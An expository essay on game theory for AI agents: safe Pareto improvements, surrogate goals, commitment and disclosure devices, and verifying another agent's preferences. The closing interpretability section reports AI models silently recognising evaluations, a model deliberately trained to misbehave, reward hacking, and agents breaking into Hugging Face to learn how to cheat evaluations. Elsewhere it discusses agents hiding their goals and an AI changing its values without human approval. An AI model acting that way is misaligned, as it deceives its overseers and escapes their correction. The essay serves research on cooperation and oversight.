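Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer suggested a different approach, which reduces the damage when agents' demands clash without changing the demands. They call it a safe Pareto improvement, meaning a change to the instructions principals give their representatives that leaves no principal worse off, no matter how the representatives would have played under the original instructions.

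*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* uses the Demand Game as its main example. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament appoints a commission, which decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. If only one country arms, it invades the other and gets a utility of 5, while the other gets −5. The remaining outcomes are as follows, with Aliceland's utility first.

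| | Both countries armed | Neither country armed |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off armed whatever the other does, so both commissions raise an army. Each then decides whether to demand the desert, and if both do, they go to war. This part of the game has three equilibria: only Aliceland demands the desert, only Bobbesia does, or each demands it with probability 1/4.

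The parliaments can see all the utilities but still can't predict which of these equilibria, if any, their commissions will play. There is no generally accepted theory for predicting this, and the parliaments appointed the commissions because they trusted the commissions' judgement more than their own. This makes it hard to agree on a fixed compromise, because if each parliament expects the other side to back down, each expects to get 2, but no outcome gives the two countries more than 2 in total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add that parties may misstate their expectations, since claiming to expect victory strengthens their bargaining position.

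Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution doesn't require a prediction. Both parliaments tell their commissions not to raise an army, and to value an unarmed clash at −3, as if it were a war. The commissions then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. If each demands it with probability 1/4, the instructions prevent a war one time in sixteen and raise each country's average utility from 0.75 to 1.

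The false value of −3 is essential. If the commissions valued a clash at its true worth of 1, demanding the desert would always be better for them, so both would demand it and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert and got 2 would be worse off, so its parliament might reject the plan.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action, and removing such actions does not change how they play the rest of the game. Second, they play two games the same way if neither contains dominated actions and the games differ only in the names of the actions and the zero and unit of each utility function. To show that representatives could satisfy both assumptions, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each commission has a book that recommends one action for every kind of game, whatever the actions are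 called.

Real representatives might not behave like this. The first assumption can fail if the commissions can make further commitments of their own or meet repeatedly. The second can fail if names and context matter. For example, a commission might be bolder when a clash means an awkward meeting in the desert than when it means war, even if its contract penalises both equally. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should be part of the description of the game. That protects the assumption, but fewer pairs of games then count as the same.

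### Improving more than the worst outcome

In the Demand Game, only the war outcome improves. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how side payments can improve other outcomes too. In one of their examples, two players each choose to dare or swerve, and the second can also concede. Conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but the second always does better by swerving than by conceding, so by default it never concedes.

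The players agree to each write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, then carry out a plan that depends on what they wrote. For example, if only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3.

| What the players write | Default result | Result with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
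| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every utility moves halfway towards 5, so the new numbers represent the same preferences as the old ones. The players should therefore write down whatever they would have done in the original game, and neither can end up worse off.

The power to destroy some of one's own utility can make more of these agreements possible. Sometimes the only way to improve an outcome for one player also improves it for the other, which would change the other's incentives. The other player can keep its incentives the same by throwing away the extra gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outside investor a contract whose value depends on what they write. With such contracts, improvements exist in almost every game except those in which the players' total payoff is the same in every outcome. In randomly generated games, these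 methods, especially side payments, produced more and larger improvements than earlier methods did.

The same reasoning can help an outsider choose which game other people will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that the outsider can sometimes tell that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how people will play either.

### When only one side can commit

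Oesterheld and Conitzer also found improvements that require only one side to change its instructions. In their example, two owners each send out a robot, and each robot chooses one of two projects. The robots also share a resource. The first robot can steal from it, and the second can control access tightly or leave it open. Stealing is always better for the first owner, so the second robot has to keep tight control, which makes both robots less productive.

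| Projects chosen by the first and second robots | Stealing and tight control | No stealing and open access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

If the first owner visibly forbids its robot to steal, the second robot will leave access open, and both owners gain, whichever projects the robots choose. The second owner's utilities all rise by 1, so its preferences between projects don't change. But the first owner's utilities rise by different amounts, which might change the robots' choice of projects. So the first owner also tells its robot to keep using the utilities 2, 1, 1 and 4 from the middle column. The robots should then choose the same projects as before, and both owners are better off.

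An owner with this power could try to get more by ordering its robot to work on project 2 without stealing, which would give the owner 5 if the other robot followed. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off, as people do in the ultimatum game, but has no such reason to retaliate against a change that benefits it.

### Surrogate goals

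An agent can use a similar idea against blackmail by adopting a surrogate goal, which gives blackmailers something new to threaten that doesn't matter under the agent's original utility function. Suppose the target in the blackmail example builds a successor that hates a certain kind of steel cube and considers the existence of one such cube as bad as the $80 of damage. If a cube costs $9 to make, the blackmailer will prefer to threaten to make one, because carrying out the original threat would cost $10.

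Suppose the successor gives in to half of all threats, as the target would have. The target's average loss falls from $55 to $15, because when the successor resists, the blackmailer now produces only a harmless cube. The blackmailer's average gain rises from $10 to $10.50. Unlike a preference never to pay, which is meant to prevent threats altogether, a surrogate goal makes them less harmful, and the blackmailer still collects its $30 half the time.

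For this to work, the successor must respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. If it gave in less often to threats about cubes, the blackmailer would return to the original threat. If it gave in more often, it would attract more blackmail. The blackmailer must also believe that the successor cares about cubes. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that a successor does not need to change its preferences generally, as long as it has a credible policy of responding to the two kinds of threat equally.

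### Agreeing on the instructions

Safe Pareto improvements depend on instructions that others can trust. In the Demand Game, a country that disarmed alone would get −5 if the other stayed armed, so each parliament's new instructions must apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that such instructions can form a program equilibrium if ordinary play gives each country at least what it could secure for itself. This result assumes that the parliaments can see each other's instructions and that the commissions must follow them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can check afterwards.

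Well-meant restrictions on AI systems could prevent them from adopting surrogate goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human.

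Even with credible instructions, the parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt. Suppose an unarmed clash could end with either an even settlement or Aliceland taking the desert peacefully. Both outcomes would be better for both countries than war, but Aliceland would prefer to take the desert and Bobbesia would prefer the even settlement. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country can accept whichever improvement the other proposes, since it will still be better off than without one. But if both countries insist on their favourite, they face the original problem again.

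DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) offer a partial solution in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both principals get 0. Each assistant may demand its principal's favourite slot in the hope that the other will give way.

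DiGiovanni and colleagues let the assistants' programs renegotiate. Each program makes its usual demand, but also has a list of fallback outcomes it would accept if the demands clash. It can adjust this list after reading the other program. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome that both accept.

Every efficient outcome in this game gives each principal at least 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the principals' beliefs, neither principal does worse by being willing to fall back to an outcome that gives both this minimum. The assistants can therefore at least settle on the third slot. They may not do any better, although tossing a coin between the first two slots would give each principal an average of 2.

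### Will the other side demand more?

Making conflict less harmful can also make aggression more attractive. In the Demand Game, the commissions still treat a clash as a war, but the parliaments know it isn't one. Aliceland might therefore appoint a commission that always demands the desert. Bobbesia could then get at most 1. It might have got 2 in the original game, so it might do better by rejecting the plan.

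The fallback in the meeting example creates the same temptation. Without it, an assistant facing a stubborn partner gets 1 for its principal by giving way and 0 by insisting. With it, insisting also gives 1, so the assistant loses nothing by being stubborn too. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result assumes that no agent bargains harder because its partner is willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk now thinks that their program needs revision, because its unconditional fallback offer invites exploitation. Partners would have less reason to demand more if the offer excluded those who had done so. But an agent would then have to know what its partner would have demanded without the offer, and partners may respond only to whether the agent uses such a program at all.

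An agent can reassure others by making the same demands whether or not they join the plan. It is unclear whether this is enough. Suppose an AI demands 60% of a resource whatever the other side decides, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part. The prospect of harmless conflict has still raised its demand. Some researchers think agents should rule out this kind of influence too. One way would be to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose from conflict.

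An agent might also refuse to take part in order to look aggressive, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists as a separate obstacle. Oesterheld has pointed out that the argument is incomplete because it compares a plan only with the default instructions. The Demand Game's replacement is better for both countries than telling the commissions to play as usual, but the guarantee does not show that it is better than other instructions a parliament could give, such as an order to demand the desert whatever happens.

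## How could agents verify one another's preferences?

Most results so far assume that agents can already see one another's utility functions. In practice, agents would have to learn one another's preferences by listening to what others say, looking at what they have done, or inspecting how they work. An agent that expects to be examined in these ways has a reason to influence what the others find.

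### Lies and real changes

In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the cautious country could gain by falsely claiming to be bolder or by actually becoming bolder. Observing its utility function prevents only the false claim.

Dai and Ngo debated this problem after Ngo objected to merging. Dai described a procedure called secure joint construction, which Dai credited to Tim Freeman. Suppose agent A wants to prove to agent B that it runs certain source code. The two agents supervise the building of a new agent and check that it runs that code. A then gives the new agent all its resources and shuts down, so B never has to find out what code A was running.

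Ngo answered that this helps only if the code contains an explicit utility function. If it is a neural network that nobody can interpret, B will know which program it faces but not its preferences. An agent can also use the procedure to make a false claim about its preferences true. If A falsely claims that it gets very angry when it doesn't get cake, it can have a successor built that really does, and B will then have to bargain with an agent whose anger it has verified.

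Dai replied that the terms of a deal should depend on the utility functions the agents started with, not on the ones they report or currently have. If the tariff depended on the country's original preferences, the country would gain nothing by becoming bolder. To find the original preferences, agents could study records of how each AI was trained, and Dai thought that a superintelligent AI could probably make a good guess at them.

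Ngo doubted this, because a more intelligent agent is better at both hiding its own goals and detecting those of others. Records from when an AI was less capable might help, but an AI whose behaviour has since improved may have sincerely changed or may just have learned to hide its aims. Ngo added that agents who could read each other's real goals would not need joint construction. They might still need it to ensure that agreements are kept, since knowing what an agent wants does not guarantee that it will keep its word.

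### What talk reveals

Promises reveal little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but talk is more informative when agents want to coordinate. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2022) studies two players who each choose left or right and get nothing unless they choose the same side. Each player has a type *u* between 0 and 1, which only that player knows. The player gets *u* if both go right and 1 − *u* if both go left. Before choosing, the players send each other messages that are not binding and do not directly affect their payoffs.

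This game has many equilibria, including some in which everyone ignores the messages. Heller and Kuzmics keep only those in which, once the players have heard each other's messages, no further conversation could move them to an equilibrium that both prefer. In all these equilibria, the players always coordinate, and they choose the side they both prefer if there is one. Their messages reveal which side each prefers, but not how strongly.

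Suppose two pedestrians meet on a narrow path. Row's type is 0.9 and Column's is 0.4, so Row would gain 0.8 if they both went right instead of left, and Column would lose only 0.2. Row cannot prove that it cares this much, because a Row with a type of 0.6 would send the same message if that got them both to go right. So when the players disagree, they have to choose a side based on something other than the strength of their preferences, such as a convention of going left.

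If all types are equally likely, players who always go left average 0.5, and players who can talk average 0.625. If players could see each other's types and always followed the stronger preference, they would average 0.667. Talking therefore provides three-quarters of the gain from seeing each other's types.

Players need very little talk to coordinate. Heller and Kuzmics cite a series of American auctions of regional radio licences in 1997, in which firms colluded by using the last digits of their bids to signal which regions they wanted. The game also has equilibria in which players reveal something about how strong their preferences are, but they often fail to coordinate in these. Claiming a strong preference has to be risky, or everyone would do it, and another round of talk could let the players remove the risk.

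### What past behaviour reveals

An agent can also look at how its partner treated others. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2018) model a very large population that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Before choosing, each agent sees a few of its partner's past actions, drawn at random from the partner's history. Nearly all the agents try to maximize their own long-run payoff, but a few follow fixed rules regardless of payoff. These few are enough to invalidate several earlier explanations of how strangers could sustain cooperation.

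Whether such records support cooperation depends on whether defecting is more tempting against cooperators or against defectors. Suppose a lone defector in the running game got 5 instead of 4. Defecting would then gain 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, so agents would be most tempted to defect against partners with no recorded defections. Partners would therefore cooperate more often with an agent that always defected than with one that cooperated, and eventually everyone would defect. If a lone defector got 3.5, defecting would be more tempting against defectors. Agents could then sustain cooperation by cooperating with partners who have no defections in the sample, defecting against those with two or more, and sometimes defecting against those with one.

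Cooperation also depends on what observers see of these past encounters. The table shows whether agents can sustain full cooperation when they observe at least two.

| What agents observe | Lone defector gets 3.5 | Lone defector gets 4 | Lone defector gets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's actions | Yes | Borderline | No |
| Both sides' actions, or only whether both cooperated | Yes | Yes | No |
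| The partner's actions towards cooperators only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If agents see only whether both sides cooperated, a single defection spoils the records of both the defector and the victim. In the running game, defecting against a cooperator gains 1, and suffering a defection while cooperating loses 3, so an extra one-in-three chance of future punishment is enough to deter defection. If the gain is 2, the chance has to be two in three. Each defection then causes more than one further defection on average, because it spoils two records, and cooperation breaks down.

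Records that show only how an agent treated cooperators can sustain cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because agents can then punish defectors without damaging their own records. Adding more information to these records can therefore make cooperation harder.

However, these records are weak evidence of what the agents want. The ordinary cooperators in Heller and Mohlin's model are selfish, and they cooperate because future partners may see what they do. An agent with assurance preferences could have the same clean record and would act differently from them only when nobody was watching.

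Even a complete record of an agent's choices would fit many utility functions. An agent that always defects may be maximising the payoffs of the running game, or it may have exactly opposite preferences and always choose what it likes least. These two kinds of agent would behave identically, so an observer can rule out the second only by assuming something about the agent's decision procedure. The 18 people in Healy's experiment who cooperated against their own reported utilities are a more realistic case, since their choices alone do not show whether they made a mistake.

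Healy's questions about lotteries can reveal a whole utility function, but only if people answer honestly. An agent that expects others to use its answers against it may answer dishonestly.

### Representatives with hidden instructions

The manager's bonus of 3 in the quantity game raised Seller 1's profit only because Seller 2 could see it, but most contracts are private. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) credits Katz with proving in 1991 that if contracts are hidden, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with representatives as without them.

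Even seeing a commitment almost perfectly may not be enough. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that a first mover loses its advantage if the other player observes its move with even slight noise. Suppose Seller 2 is certain that Seller 1 will sell 6 units, but sometimes misreads the number. If Seller 2 reads 4.5, it will assume it has misread the number and still sell 3. Seller 1 can then sell 4.5 and earn 20.25 instead of 18, so Seller 2 was wrong to be certain. The only quantities that both sellers can confidently expect are the original 4 and 4. The same reasoning applies to a manager's bonus.

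This problem arises because Seller 2 cannot tell a wrong reading from a correct one. If Seller 2 saw the exact number 99% of the time and nothing the other 1%, Seller 1 would keep nearly all of its advantage. Agents who inspect each other's preferences may therefore need to know when an inspection has failed, even if failures are rare.

Koçkesen and Ok found that a hidden contract can still help an agent if others can see that it has hired a delegate. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder that plays for itself accepts $1. It can instead hire a delegate for $1, under either a tough contract that pays the delegate for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one, or a weak contract that pays it for accepting either. The proposer can see that the responder has hired a delegate but can't see the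 contract.

If the proposer thinks the chance of a weak contract is more than one in five, it will offer $1, and hiring a delegate will be a waste of money. This is one equilibrium. But Koçkesen and Ok argue that the proposer should consider why a responder would pay for a delegate. A responder that hired one and gave it a weak contract would have nothing left after the fee, whereas it could have had $1 by playing for itself. The only good reason to hire a delegate is to give it a tough contract, so the proposer should offer $5, which leaves the responder with $4 after the fee.

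They prove a similar result for many games in which two players move in turn and only one can hire a delegate. The original game must have another Nash equilibrium that is better for the player who hires and in which the other player still responds sensibly at every point. Hiring must also be cheap enough, and the player who hires must not be able to renegotiate the contract in secret.

The inference is weaker if people hire delegates for other reasons, such as expertise. It also depends on the delegate's fee. If delegates were free, a responder would lose nothing by hiring one with a weak contract, so the proposer would learn less from seeing a delegate. The result also doesn't help the seller with the hidden bonus, because the quantity game has only one Nash equilibrium.

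### Revealing preferences only to those who reciprocate

An agent may have no reason to hide its preferences from a partner that will treat it fairly, but it can lose a lot by revealing them to one that won't. A buyer who reveals that it values a painting at $70 may face a demand for $69.99. During Dai and Ngo's exchange, another participant suggested that AIs might learn to show their internals only to AIs that offer to do the same. The participant compared this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place. If a flock of geese set off a radar warning, a spy could report that no attack was under way.

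DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, had already worked out what agents could achieve in this way. In their model, each player has private information, called its type, drawn at random with probabilities that everyone knows. Each player then submits a device, such as a program, whose behaviour can depend on the other players' devices. The device determines the player's action and whether the others learn the player's type. It can withhold the type but cannot misreport it.

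DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that the players can get a given set of expected payoffs in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The players could achieve these payoffs with a joint plan that specifies what to do for each combination of types. The plan may use a random signal that everyone sees.
- Every player, whatever its type, expects at least as much as it could secure if the others set out to punish it. The punishers know each other's types but hide them from their target.

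To support such a plan, each device reveals its player's type and plays its part if all the other devices are the agreed ones. If one player submits a different device, the other devices reveal nothing to that player and play actions that punish them.

Disclosure devices remove the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite found in bargaining, where ensuring that every worthwhile trade went ahead required an outside subsidy. The traders can agree to reveal their values to each other and trade at a price midway between them whenever the buyer's value is higher. A trader that submits a different device gets no trade. Neither side can lie about its value, so no subsidy is needed.

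Agents who can prove their types often don't need such devices. A country with the strongest possible army would want to prove it. The next strongest would then want to prove its own strength to avoid looking weaker than it is, and so on until only the weakest had nothing to gain. But this process can fail when the proof exposes something else, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example of weapons inspectors who would also discover a country's weak point.

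Suppose two countries dispute territory worth $100, and war would cost each of them $10. Country 2 has a 70% chance of winning if its army is strong and a 30% chance if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is only a 10% chance that the army is strong, so it offers $20, which a weak Country 2 would accept. A strong Country 2 expects $60 from fighting, so it refuses, and Country 1 gets $20 on average from the war. Inspectors could prevent this war by showing Country 1 that the army is strong, but they would also reveal a weak point that Country 1 could attack, so Country 2 keeps them out.

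With conditional devices, Country 2 can admit the inspectors on the condition that Country 1's device rules out such an attack and offers a strong opponent $70. If the inspectors find a strong army, both countries get $10 more than they would have from war. If they find a weak army, Country 2 gets $20 as before.

The theorem's devices cooperate only with the exact devices in the agreement, as CliqueBot does. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapted Oesterheld's more flexible simulating program so that it reveals its type when it cooperates. The programs share a random signal, so copies all stop checking at the same time and the simulations eventually end. Because the program sometimes cooperates without a full check, it is slightly exploitable. If the probability that controls this, ε, is 1%, a player could gain at most about 2% of the game's highest payoff by submitting a different program.

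Agents would still have to prove that the code they show is the code they run, and showing it might reveal the private information it was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's code but cannot act on anything outside. The copies report only the agreed information. If one tries to send out anything else, the box deletes everything inside it.

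They conceded in 2023 that no existing institution or AI system was transparent enough to meet their assumptions. Separately trained neural networks might also be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers had planned for it. In the model, chance determines each player's type. If an agent could instead change its utility function before revealing it, the device would truthfully reveal the new one, which is the manipulation that worried Ngo.

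### Reading the goals of AI systems

An AI system's behaviour in tests is weak evidence of its goals if the system can recognise a test. Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

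Researchers therefore also study activations, the lists of numbers a neural network computes as it works. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activation the description must contain.

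When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods and also tested the technique on a model deliberately trained to misbehave. AI agents investigated this model more successfully with the descriptions than without them, sometimes even when they could not see its training data. But the technique's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be faithful or even readable, so a plausible description may still be wrong.

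Other tools look for a specific kind of behaviour. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend. Goodfire built detectors for this signal that work while a model is running. It gives the example of hundreds of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in alone would not have revealed that the agents were trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation, since a human hacker might have done the same thing for money or trade secrets.

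These tools are far from showing an AI's whole utility function. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Some of Anthropic's monitors are already built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), researchers still poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

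Developers can also inspect their own model's activations whenever they like, which a rival agent could not do. For two AI systems to read each other this way, each owner would have to give the other access to its system's internals. That access could expose much more than the system's goals, so the owners would face the same problem as the country with the weak point.

### Who gains from being readable?

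Agents with simple, explicit goals are easier to verify, so they may make deals more easily. Dai worried that this would put pressure on everyone else, including humans, to adopt such goals before they understood what they should want. Ngo at first doubted that agents with explicit utility functions would be competitive enough for this to matter, but then thought of companies, whose goal of making money for their shareholders is fairly explicit. This helps them raise funds and merge.

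Ngo found the same pattern in politics. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because the interests of the two royal families stood in for the much messier interests of their peoples. If a small council came to control advanced AI, a dictator could easily agree to join in return for a seat, while a democracy might hesitate to give its current leader so much power. Monarchies and dictatorships are easy to bargain with because the deal only has to satisfy the ruler.

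Dai expected the pressure to grow once AIs could try out many more kinds of goals than companies and countries can. Ngo was more hopeful, because most agents at any time would not want their own goals simplified and so would have a reason to agree on limits to this kind of competition. Another participant thought that complicated goals need not be much of a handicap, because an AI acting for humans could keep them alive and return the resources to them later without first spelling out everything they value.
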